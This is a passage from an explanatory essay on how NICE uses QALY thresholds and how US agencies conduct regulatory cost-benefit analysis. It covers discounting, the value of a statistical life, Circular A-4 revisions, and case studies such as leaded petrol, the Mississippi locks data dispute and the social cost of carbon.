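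NICE thus conceded that dying soon was too narrow a test. People with cystic fibrosis or hepatitis D could now qualify. But NICE also wanted the change to cost no more than the old exception, so some patients with advanced cancer received less weight than before. In 2024, even after applying the severity weighting, NICE turned down Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that about 1,000 women in England and Wales could have used. Critics blamed the new weights, but NICE blamed the price and said the drug would not necessarily have received the full 1.7 weighting under the old rules.

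Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues found in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that the average weight was 1.116 in earlier decisions and 1.125 in decisions under the new system, so the overall cost had probably changed little. But four of the six researchers worked for NICE, and the comparison treats every decision as equally expensive, regardless of how many patients it affects. One lung cancer treatment that would probably have qualified under the old exception received no extra weight in the new system because its patients' loss was slightly below the 85% cut-off.

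The most generous exception is for very rare diseases, where the limit is £100,000 per QALY and can rise to £300,000 for drugs with very large benefits. NICE says the limit is higher because medicines for so few patients are difficult to develop and test. Yet *NICE's new methods* quotes NICE's view that "there is no case for a specific modifier for rarity", and finds little evidence that the public wants one. The exception allows a higher price to be justified by a company's costs, which the standard threshold does not take into account.

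All these exceptions share a flaw. If a new drug for severely ill people displaces care for other severely ill people, NICE gives extra weight to the QALYs gained but not to the QALYs lost. It may therefore approve a drug that makes severely ill patients worse off as a group.

Patients can sometimes get round the threshold without a formal exception. After NICE rejected the cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi, patients and politicians campaigned until the health service negotiated a secret discount with Vertex, the drug's manufacturer. Angelis and colleagues note that hospital spending on respiratory medicines more than doubled, from £224 million in 2019 to £482 million in 2020, as a deal for three of Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs took effect.

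### Does the QALY discriminate against disabled people?

Suppose a drug for a fatal illness costs £240,000 and gives patients ten more years of life. Patients who are otherwise in full health gain ten QALYs, so the ICER is £24,000 per QALY. Patients who also have a permanent disability with a weight of 0.6 gain only six QALYs, so their ICER is £40,000 per QALY. A health service that applied a limit of £30,000 per QALY to each group separately would fund the drug for the first group but not for the second, whose patients would die of the illness.

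NICE assesses drugs for whole groups of patients and would not normally divide those groups by an unrelated disability. The problem is more realistic when the illness itself is disabling, as with a drug that prolongs life for people with muscular dystrophy but does not restore their strength. The philosopher John Harris argued against NICE's approach in *It's Not NICE to Discriminate* (2005), saying that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to treatment, whatever their health. The QALY's weights come from the general public, and many disabled people rate their own lives more highly than the public does.

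Defenders of the QALY reply that a low weight also helps disabled people. If life with paralysis had a weight of 1, curing paralysis would gain no QALYs, and a health service that relied on QALYs would have no reason to buy the treatment. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to set every weight to 1, but it doesn't answer Harris. The QALY uses the same weight to value curing a disability and saving a disabled person's life, and the first value need not determine the second.

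The equal value of life years gained counts every added year at the average weight for the general population, about 0.85, but still counts improvements in quality during the years patients would have lived anyway. In the example, both groups gain 8.5 units, at about £28,200 each. The drawback is that a drug adding ten years in severe pain scores the same as one adding ten comfortable years. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, publishes this measure alongside the QALY. That seems sensible, because a large gap between the two shows where the QALY's lower weight for years lived with a disability affects the result.

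The objection has had far more legal effect in the United States than in Britain. Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer treatments. A state commission ranked more than 1,600 combinations of condition and treatment by cost-effectiveness. The draft list ranked capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix because capping was cheap. The commission then abandoned the formula and rearranged the list using its own judgement.

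Oregon still needed federal permission, and in 1992 the George H. W. Bush administration refused it. The revised list drew on a survey of how Oregonians rated different states of health. Federal officials concluded that this undervalued the lives of disabled people and violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon took the ratings out, and the Clinton administration approved the plan in 1993.

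Congress later restricted the QALY directly. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices but bars it from using evidence that treats extending the life of a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending another person's. A 2024 federal rule also limits how organisations that receive federal health funding may use measures that discount disabled people's lives. The House of Representatives passed a broader ban for federal health programmes in February 2024, but the bill lapsed without a Senate vote.

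These laws restrict particular uses of the QALY, but researchers can still calculate it. The laws protect disabled people from one kind of unequal treatment. Medicare still has to decide what to pay for, though, and if it decides without a published formula, it can disadvantage them in ways that are harder to see.

### The 2026 increase

The United States also pressed Britain to pay more for medicines. On 1 December 2025 the two governments announced a deal to exempt British pharmaceutical exports from American tariffs for at least three years. In return, Britain agreed to raise NICE's standard range to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY and to spend about 25% more on innovative treatments. The severity weights multiply the new limit too, so the maximum for the most severe diseases in the standard programme rose from £51,000 to £59,500.

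NICE had always controlled its own threshold, so ministers gave themselves the power to set it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports on a five-week consultation that drew 203 responses. About 76% of respondents opposed letting NICE skip consultation on changes that follow from a minister's direction, and many of the written comments warned of political interference. Most businesses that replied wanted ministers to have wider powers over NICE's methods. The government kept its original plan, which lets ministers direct the threshold for ordinary medicines and for very rare diseases but leaves NICE in control of its other methods. The new threshold range took effect in April 2026.

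The government believes elected politicians should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new medicines. It also wanted to keep drug companies investing in Britain and to get patients treatments that NICE might have rejected on cost. The ABPI had asked for a much larger increase. It argued that inflation alone would have taken the upper limit to about £56,800, Pharmaceutical Technology reports. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation, questioned why anyone should adjust the threshold for inflation when the original number had no evidence behind it.

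NICE (2025) expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70. The larger effect may be on the prices of those 70. A company whose drug adds 0.5 QALYs per patient can now ask for £17,500 per patient instead of £15,000. If 10,000 patients take the drug each year, the health service pays an extra £25 million a year for the same health benefit. If that money would otherwise have produced one QALY for every £15,000 spent, other patients lose nearly 1,700 QALYs. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues complain that nobody assessed this effect before the government agreed to the change.

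They also cite an estimate by Claxton and Sculpher that each extra £1 billion a year spent on new medicines could lead to about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. That is about £8,300 per QALY, well below the £15,000 the government uses. Even at the government's figure, the loss would be about 67,000 QALYs. The Treasury could avoid cuts to existing care by providing new money, but, as Gainsbury told The Pharmaceutical Journal, the health service could still have bought more health by spending that money elsewhere.

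### Health gained and forgone

Naci and colleagues tried to add up the effects of NICE's recommendations over two decades. They covered 183 new drugs, estimated from sales data that 19.8 million patients had received them, and multiplied the number of patients by the extra QALYs and costs in each appraisal. The drugs added 3.75 million QALYs and cost the health service an extra £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, that money could have produced 5 million QALYs in existing services. This meant a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs, of which cancer drugs accounted for 870,000. The drugs' extra cost would have had to be a median of 42% lower to avoid a loss.

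The result depends heavily on the assumption that the health service could otherwise have produced a QALY for £15,000. The drugs cost £75.1 billion and produced 3.75 million QALYs, an average of about £20,000 each, so they did harm overall only if the health service could have produced a QALY for less than that. At £30,000 per QALY, the loss becomes a gain of about 1.25 million QALYs. The available estimates, including that of Claxton and colleagues, suggest a figure below £20,000, so a loss is more likely than a gain, but its size is uncertain.

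The study also stops in 2020. More than half of the appraisals dated from 2015 or later, and only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheaper copies by the end of the period. Cutting the prices of those 35 made little difference to the total, but the calculation leaves out later years, when other patents expire. Woods and colleagues' example shows that those years can matter a great deal. The ABPI's reply, *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, pointed out that companies repay the health service when spending on branded medicines grows too fast. Naci and colleagues left out these rebates because they were fairly low at the time. On the other hand, they may have overstated the benefits, since they used the lowest ICER whenever a committee gave several, and many cancer drugs had not yet been shown to prolong life.

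Even so, England might not have been better off without the QALY. The study compares NICE's decisions with a better use of the same money, but a health service without a threshold might have paid even more. In 2015 NICE's chief executive, Andrew Dillon, told Pharmafile that drug companies "need the discipline of a critical market", and that a threshold of £13,000 would shut out most new treatments unless companies cut prices more than they ever had. Discounts like the one for Orkambi suggest that NICE does impose this discipline, but the discounts are secret, so it is impossible to say how much the health service has saved. The threshold has not kept most new medicines out of England, which ranked sixth of 36 European countries for their availability in a 2024 industry survey.

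The clearest benefit may be that critics could estimate how much health people had lost because of NICE's decisions, since NICE published its ICERs and its reasons. This would be very hard in a system that relied on private negotiation. It is becoming harder in England too. NICE has blacked out more and more figures over the past decade, and it refused a freedom of information request from Naci and colleagues for some of the missing QALYs. They warn that nobody will be able to repeat their analysis for later years unless the practice changes.

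## What does a cost-benefit mandate require an agency to calculate?

NICE uses the QALY to decide how to spend a health budget. When an American agency limits a pollutant or requires a safety device, most of the cost falls outside its own budget, and the rule may affect prices, jobs, health and wildlife at once. Cost-benefit analysis therefore expresses all these effects in dollars.

The Flood Control Act of 1936 made the Army Corps of Engineers count a project's benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue". The Corps therefore added up gains across the whole country, whoever received them, and analysts still do this by default. The act covered only federal construction. In 1978 President Carter ordered agencies to analyse the economic effects of their major regulations, and in February 1981 President Reagan went much further with Executive Order 12291.

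For each major rule, agencies now had to describe the costs, the benefits and the difference between them, including effects that they could not express in money. Reagan also barred them from regulating "unless the potential benefits to society for the regulation outweigh the potential costs", as the law firm Arnold & Porter recounts in *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). In 1993, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 replaced this with a softer test, that the benefits must "justify" the costs. Clinton's order, which is still in force, also tells agencies to consider fairness and effects that are hard to measure.

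### Who checks the analysis, and when it decides

An agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA can return the draft for more work, and the agency normally cannot publish the rule until the review ends.

An agency must do the full analysis for rules with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million, or with serious harmful effects on, for example, jobs or public health. President Biden raised the figure to $200 million in 2023, but OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) uses $100 million again. Reagan chose that figure in 1981, and prices have more than tripled since, so it now covers rules with much smaller real effects. Even so, most rules don't need the full analysis. In the year to September 2003, only 37 of the 349 final rules that the budget office reviewed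 were major, according to OMB (2004). Independent agencies, such as the Federal Reserve, were then exempt from this review. President Trump brought them into it in February 2025, except on monetary policy.

Courts do not enforce these orders, so an agency that skips the analysis answers to the president. A statute that sets a different test takes precedence. For example, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs in setting them. For new industrial equipment, the same act requires the EPA to consider the cost of pollution controls, but an appeals court ruled in 1973 that the agency need not compare that cost with the monetary value of cleaner air.

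The EPA has often published the comparison anyway. When it tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it promised up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent in the first paragraph of its press release, as Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) note in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. The EPA could use that figure to defend the standard in public, even though it could not lawfully base the standard on it. Where a statute leaves the agency more choice, the analysis can influence the rule itself.

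### From a safety rule to a sum of money

Suppose an agency wants landlords to fit carbon monoxide sensors to a million gas boilers in apartment buildings. Each sensor costs $1,000 and lasts 20 years, so the rule costs $1 billion at the start.

The agency first needs a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. These boilers now kill 16 people a year, but new city inspections will soon reduce that to ten, which is the baseline. Engineers expect the sensors to prevent 70% of those ten deaths, or seven a year, along with 200 non-fatal poisonings.

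Next, the agency puts a money value on these effects. It can value a poisoning at the cost of treatment, lost work and suffering, say $50,000. For deaths, it uses what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life:

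value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ reduction in each person's risk.

If people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million. US agencies have recently used somewhat higher values. Researchers estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers receive in dangerous jobs, and from surveys.

The $10 million is not the price of a person's life. Nobody in the example pays more than $100, and nobody knows whose death the money will prevent. We cannot infer from the figure how much someone would pay to escape certain death, which might be everything they own. We also cannot infer how much they would accept in order to die, and probably no sum would be enough.

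It is also far more than NICE would pay. NICE's old upper limit of £30,000 per QALY justified spending at most £1.2 million to save someone who would then live 40 years in full health. The figures differ partly because NICE's threshold is meant to reflect opportunity cost, whereas the American figure reflects what people would pay.

With these values, the sensors provide $80 million a year in benefits for 20 years, with $70 million a year from deaths avoided and $10 million from poisonings avoided.

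### Discounting

The landlords pay now, but the benefits arrive over two decades. To compare them, the agency converts each future amount into its value today:

value today = future amount ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years.

The discount rate greatly affects the present value of benefits that are decades away. A benefit of $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $372 million today at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. A project that costs $100 million now and yields that benefit is worth more than it costs at 3%, but not at 7%.

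The budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, tells agencies to show results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate was roughly what long-term government bonds had earned after inflation, which the office used as a guide to how people trade present consumption for future consumption. The higher rate was the average pre-tax return on private investment and suits rules whose costs reduce such investment.

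The agency should also compare alternatives. Suppose 400,000 of the boilers are old, and fitting sensors only to those would prevent six of the seven deaths and 170 of the 200 poisonings.

| | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boilers: benefits | $1,308 million | $1,190 million | $848 million |
| All boilers: benefits minus $1,000 million cost | +$308 million | +$190 million | −$152 million |
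| Old boilers only: benefits minus $400 million cost | +$720 million | +$619 million | +$326 million |

The full rule's benefits exceed its costs at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%, and the narrower rule has higher net benefits at every rate. Extending the rule to the newer boilers costs another $600 million and adds only $171 million of benefits at 3%. An agency that only checked whether benefits exceeded costs could miss that the narrower rule is better.

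The baseline matters as much as the discount rate. If the agency had left out the new inspections and started from 16 deaths a year, it would have credited the sensors with preventing about 11 of them, and the full rule would have passed even at a 7% rate.

Under Circular A-4, an agency should also give ranges for its estimates and, where possible, probabilities. If the sensors prevented only five deaths a year instead of seven, the full rule would fail at 3% too. If they prevented nine, it would pass at 7%. The narrower rule passes in both cases if the old boilers' share of the deaths stays the same, so the agency could choose it without resolving the uncertainty. Costs are uncertain as well. Hubbell and Krupnick point out that analysts cannot predict what cheaper ways to comply firms will invent.

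Discounting is hardest to accept when the future benefit is a life saved. Carcinogens may take decades to kill, so limiting one today might prevent a death 25 years from now. If an agency values preventing a death at $10 million, it would count that benefit as $4.8 million at a 3% discount rate and $1.8 million at 7%. The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, objected in *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* that this treats a life saved tomorrow as worth less than one saved today, and makes rules to prevent cancer less likely to pass.

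Economists reply that an agency cannot sensibly discount costs but not lives. If $10 million saves one life now, the same money invested at 3% for 25 years would grow to about $21 million and save two. Waiting another 25 years would save more than four, so an agency that didn't discount lives would always do better to postpone the rule. This is a good argument for discounting lives at some rate, but not for a rate as high as 7%.

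### Effects without a price, and who pays

The sensors may also give tenants peace of mind. If nobody has estimated what that is worth, the agency describes it in words and adds nothing to the total. The agency can still calculate how large this benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. At a 7% discount rate, the full rule's costs exceed its counted benefits by $152 million, or about $14.4 million a year. If two million households live in the buildings, the rule breaks even when each household values its peace of mind at $7.20 a year. Readers can judge whether that is plausible.

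Such gaps can be very large. For several decades, most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation have come from reducing deaths from fine particles and ozone, but in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on those reductions.

The total also doesn't reflect who gains and who loses. If the landlords recover their costs by raising rents, tenants lose exactly what landlords gain, so the net benefit stays the same. The agency may report the shift separately.

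The whole purpose of some rules is to shift money from one group to another. In 2024 the US Treasury announced a set of measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which it expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration later proposed to reverse one of them, its analysis found only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in businesses' compliance costs. Leiserson uses this case in *Reforming regulation* (2026) to argue that the method is biased against taxes and benefits that redistribute money, because it counts compliance costs but not the money transferred. Transfer rules, including those for Social Security and food assistance, made up roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA's review between 2002 and 2023. Leiserson would exempt them from the method, though he considers it useful for many environmental rules.

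### The dispute over pricing lives

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known case against the method in *Priceless* (2004). They argued that life, health and nature are not goods for sale, so any price for them is artificial. They considered wages a poor guide to the value of safety, because workers may not know how dangerous a job is or may have no better offer. A worker in a dangerous job at least receives extra pay for the risk, unlike a tenant with a faulty boiler. They also thought that analysts tend to overstate costs and leave out benefits, and that technical detail hides political choices from the public. They preferred more direct standards, such as requiring firms to use the best available technology.

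Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defended the method in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). He argued that people worry too much about vivid dangers and too little about dull ones, and that estimating consequences helps correct this. After one widely reported poisoning, for example, the public might demand sensors on every boiler. Sensors on the newer boilers would cost $600 million and prevent about 20 deaths over 20 years, or $30 million per death prevented. Defenders of the method add that an agency puts an implicit price on life whichever way it decides, and that it is better to state the price openly.

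The boiler rule offers some support to both sides. At a 3% discount rate, the narrower rule has higher net benefits than the full one unless the value of a statistical life exceeds about $39 million, so the agency can rank the two without knowing that value precisely. But whether the full rule's benefits exceed its costs depends on that value. The critics' objection is therefore stronger against using the total to decide whether a rule passes than against using the analysis to compare options. Their complaint about who bears the risk applies to both uses.

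In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore took a position between the two. They agreed that the method as practised was biased against regulation, but thought its supporters could remove the bias, and they urged environmental groups to help. Revesz got the chance to try when he became head of OIRA in January 2023.

### Circular A-4 in 2003, 2023 and 2025

In November 2023 the budget office replaced the 2003 circular. It dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, which falls gradually to 1.1% for effects about 140 years away. Under the new circular, the agency in the example would have reported a gain of $308 million from the full rule, and would not have reported a 7% result that gave readers a reason to doubt that gain.

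The revision also encouraged a more global view of costs and benefits, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes, which matters especially for the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. And it let agencies give more weight to effects on poorer people:

weight = (median income ÷ the group's income)^1.4.

A dollar gained or lost by someone on half the median income thus counted as about $2.64, and a dollar for someone on twice the median as $0.38. If tenants had the lower income and landlords the higher, each extra dollar of rent would count as a net loss of $2.26 instead of canceling out.

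Some of the changes worried experts who did not oppose revising the circular. Blomquist, one of the draft's peer reviewers, collected the reviewers' comments in *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (2024). Joseph Aldy, an economist, found a lower main rate reasonable but had concerns about using only one rate. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, warned that a single rate would convey "a false sense of precision and certainty". The boiler example supports their concern because it shows how much a reader learns from seeing the result at several rates.

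The revised circular was in force too briefly for anyone to learn much from it. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Cordes (2026), another of the peer reviewers, describes both the adoption and the reversal.

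In late 2026, agencies work under Clinton's 1993 order and the 2003 circular, which sets discount rates of 3% and 7%. The cost-benefit requirement also covers tax rules, which earlier presidents had mostly exempted. In November, Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) reported on a renewed call to exempt them.

Trump's 2025 order added a second constraint, on costs alone. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and use the savings to offset the new costs, unless the law prevents it. The budget office also limits the total cost that each agency's rules may add each year. The narrower boiler rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $619 million at 3%, but the agency would still have to offset the rule's $400 million cost. The savings from the repealed regulations would count in full, even if those regulations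 had been worth more than they cost.

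## How did agencies, courts and presidents use the cost-benefit requirement?

President Reagan's 1981 order was part of a drive to reduce regulation, and limits on lead in petrol were an early target. In 1982 the EPA considered letting refiners add more lead, which they used to stop engines knocking. The agency's own economists then produced an analysis that supported removing almost all lead from petrol.

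*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz et al., 1985) estimated that cutting the limit on lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 would cost about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion. Almost half of the benefits came from lower maintenance bills, because leaded petrol corrodes engines and exhausts. Most of the rest came from avoiding medical treatment and special schooling for children with high levels of lead in their blood. Newer evidence linked lead to high blood pressure in adults, and counting that effect would have added another $5.9 billion in benefits. That evidence was less certain, but the estimated benefits exceeded the costs without it.

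The limit fell to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters, partly because food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead. In 1987 a similar calculation helped persuade the Reagan administration to support the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Most of the benefit in that calculation came from preventing skin cancer.

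Even the lead case has critics. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey (2005), in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, point out that the EPA began reducing lead in the 1970s without a cost-benefit analysis. The later fall in children's blood lead gave the 1985 economists much of their evidence, so an agency that had waited for a convincing calculation might never have started.

### How accurate the forecasts were

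Agencies rarely check whether their forecasts were right. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, 2000) did so for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. It found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of about half of the rules and underestimated it for only a few.

Total costs came out lower than agencies had estimated, mainly because the rules achieved less than expected. Either the agency got the baseline wrong or some firms did not comply. Supporters of regulation often cite the lower costs to argue that rules are better value than they look, but the benefits were lower too. If an agency expects to remove 100,000 tonnes of pollution at $500 each and removes only 70,000, the cost falls from $50 million to $35 million, and the benefits shrink with it. Estimates of the cost per unit of pollution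 removed were too low about as often as they were too high. The exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where agencies consistently overestimated unit costs, probably because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

When governments build things themselves, the errors tend to be in the opposite direction. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. A later study by the same researchers found that new railways carried on average only about half the forecast number of passengers. With errors of that size, a railway forecast to cost £100 million and bring £130 million in benefits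 would cost £145 million and bring perhaps £65 million in benefits.

Forecasts had not improved in 70 years, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters were misrepresenting costs to get projects approved. They argued that honest forecasters would sometimes overestimate costs and would learn from experience. But Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* that the same pattern can arise without deception. If a government approves the projects that look best, it will tend to pick those whose forecasts happened to be too optimistic.

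The British remedy works in either case. In 2003 the Treasury told departments to correct for optimism, and in 2004 the Department for Transport published standard uplifts, which are percentages to add to cost estimates, based on past overruns. A rail promoter had to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. For roads the figures were 15% and 32%. The uplifts were applied early on to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. Its promoters had added £64 million for contingencies, but the uplifts raised the estimate to £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

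This is much like the flat deduction in Hennessy and Goodhart's model and has the same weakness. A planner who has already allowed for problems gets the same uplift as one who has not, so careful projects look too expensive. A promoter who knows the uplift can also start from a lower estimate.

### The Upper Mississippi locks

Large errors don't show whether anyone meant to mislead. But in one case at the Army Corps of Engineers, investigators could see who changed a number.

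In the 1990s the Corps studied whether to spend about $1 billion on longer locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. The economist Donald Sweeney led the economic analysis, and his team found that the costs exceeded the benefits. The Corps removed him from the project. In February 2000 he told the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, that officials had changed the data to justify construction.

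The main dispute was over N, a number for how readily grain shippers would stop using barges if delays at the locks raised their costs. A lower N meant that shippers were more likely to keep using barges despite the delays, and so would gain more from larger locks. The economists had set N at 1.5, but in June 1999 Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the district responsible for the study, changed it to 1.2.

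The Army's inspector general agreed with Sweeney that officials had manipulated the data to justify the project (*Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project*, Government Executive, 2000). Senior officers had ordered the changes knowing they were mathematically flawed, according to News On 6's *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data*. The inspector general also found a bias towards large projects, possibly throughout the Corps, whose leaders planned to increase its civil works budget by 20%. However, he found no evidence of blatant fraud, according to *Army Corps of Engineers*, a report for Congress by Carter (2001).

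Mudd defended himself in a statement included in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002). He said the economists had chosen 1.5 because it was the median of an expert panel's range and gave believable results. He thought this was too weak a basis for such an important study, so he had his staff calculate a value from a survey of grain shipments in Iowa. Critics replied that he had ignored Illinois. The Army sent letters of admonishment to Mudd and two other officers but did not formally reprimand him, because it accepted that he had believed in his method.

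Sweeney's original figure was not reliable either. According to Mudd's statement, Sweeney said after the inquiry that he would not be comfortable with 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0, and would have preferred a different formula. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found the model's theory sound but the Corps' application of it flawed. It said the Corps should not use the results and should explore cheaper ways to manage barge traffic before building, as Government Executive's *Report finds Army Corps used flawed data on river project* (2001) reports. The study forecast barge traffic 50 years ahead, which left so much room for honest disagreement that officials who wanted larger locks could find a defensible reason for the number that favoured them.

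The Corps later proposed a larger plan costing $5.3 billion, according to *CORPS VIOLATES ITS OWN RULES ON MISSISSIPPI STUDY*, a complaint by PEER, a campaign group for public employees. In 2007 Congress authorised seven new locks. The same act required independent experts to review studies of most Corps projects costing more than $45 million, so that finding such problems would depend less on employees risking their careers.

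### Avoiding review

In *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013), the law professor Jennifer Nou describes how agencies can also try to avoid the analysis. An agency can split a rule with an annual effect of $180 million into two of $90 million, each below the $100 million threshold for a full analysis. It can issue guidance instead of a binding rule. It can also send OIRA a draft shortly before a legal deadline, leaving little time to object.

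Nou's article mainly theorizes about what agencies have reason to do and gives examples, so it cannot show how often they do it. In *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, she and Edward Stiglitz (2016) collected broader evidence on a related tactic, leaving planned rules off the public agenda where agencies are supposed to list them. About 70% of the rules agencies proposed between 1983 and 2014 had not appeared there beforehand. The pattern suggested that agencies were hiding rules from Congress more than from the president. This is some reason to doubt that agencies widely evade White House review, although OIRA learns about many rules in other ways.

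As with the vans at 69 decibels, a cluster of rules just under $100 million would not prove that agencies were avoiding the cost-benefit requirement, because some might have found a cheaper way to achieve the same result.

### When judges check the analysis

Courts don't enforce the presidents' orders, but they can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary or fails a test in the statute. Two court decisions made economic analysis much more important in these cases.

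In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted them, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. The cost per life was far higher for some products, such as asbestos pipe, where a ban would save three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome way of preventing an unreasonable risk, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The judges objected that the EPA had not properly examined options between a total ban and doing nothing, and that it had discounted costs but not lives.

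The court had found a real weakness, the same one as in the boiler sensor rule, where a good average hid a poor return on the newer boilers. The EPA could have responded by banning only the worst products, but it largely gave up, and it did not complete another ban under that part of the act for more than 25 years. Congress removed the least-burdensome test in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that Americans still imported.

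In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court reviewed a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The rule would have let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company for three years put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. The law required the commission to consider efficiency, competition and the raising of capital, but not to do a cost-benefit analysis. The court nevertheless struck down the rule because the commission had neither estimated certain costs nor explained why it could not, and had relied on weak evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance.

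The commission did not appeal. In 2012 it told staff to involve economists from the start of each rule, and it hired more of them. Defenders of the decision can cite these changes as an improvement. But the law professor John Coates worked through six rules in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015) and concluded that precise estimates of their effects would be little more than guesses. If he is right, judges who demand numbers in this field may get longer analyses that are no more accurate.

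The Supreme Court has since been more flexible. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), it held that the EPA must consider costs before deciding whether to regulate mercury from power plants, but it did not require a formal analysis in dollars. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR in a report carried by GBH that no enforceable rule requires the agency to weigh costs and benefits in any particular way.

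### The social cost of carbon

A 2008 court ruling on fuel economy standards also led agencies to include a price for carbon dioxide, known as the social cost of carbon, in their analyses. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces what happened next. The values below are for emissions in about 2030, in the prices of slightly different years.

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per tonne |
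|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2010 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 |
| First Trump administration, 2019 | United States only | 7% to 3% | $1 to $8 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 |
| Biden administration, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% to 1.5% | $140 to $380 |

A rule that costs $40 for each tonne of emissions it avoids and has no other benefits would have passed a cost-benefit test in 2010, failed in 2019, passed again in 2021 and passed easily in 2023.

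Some of the change came from inflation and better science, including newer research and advice from the National Academies that informed the 2023 estimates. But the fall under Trump came almost entirely from counting only damage within the United States and using a 7% discount rate. The GAO, Congress's audit office, compared estimates for 2020 emissions at the same 3% rate and in the same prices, and found that counting only domestic damage reduced the value from $50 to $7. Using 7% reduced it much further, because damage a century away counts for about 1/45 as much at 7% as at 3%.

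Each side accused the other of manipulation. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, complained that Obama's officials had ignored their own guidance, which called for domestic estimates and a 7% discount rate. The Institute for Policy Integrity, at New York University, calculated that Trump's choices left out about 98% of the damage.

There are serious arguments both for and against counting climate damage outside the United States. An American agency answers to Americans, and the 2003 circular directs it to focus on them. But damage abroad can also hurt Americans, and other countries may be less willing to cut emissions if the United States ignores the harm it does to them. More climate data would not settle how much the government should care about foreigners or future generations. The official value reflected each president's answer to that question, although it looked like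 an empirical estimate.

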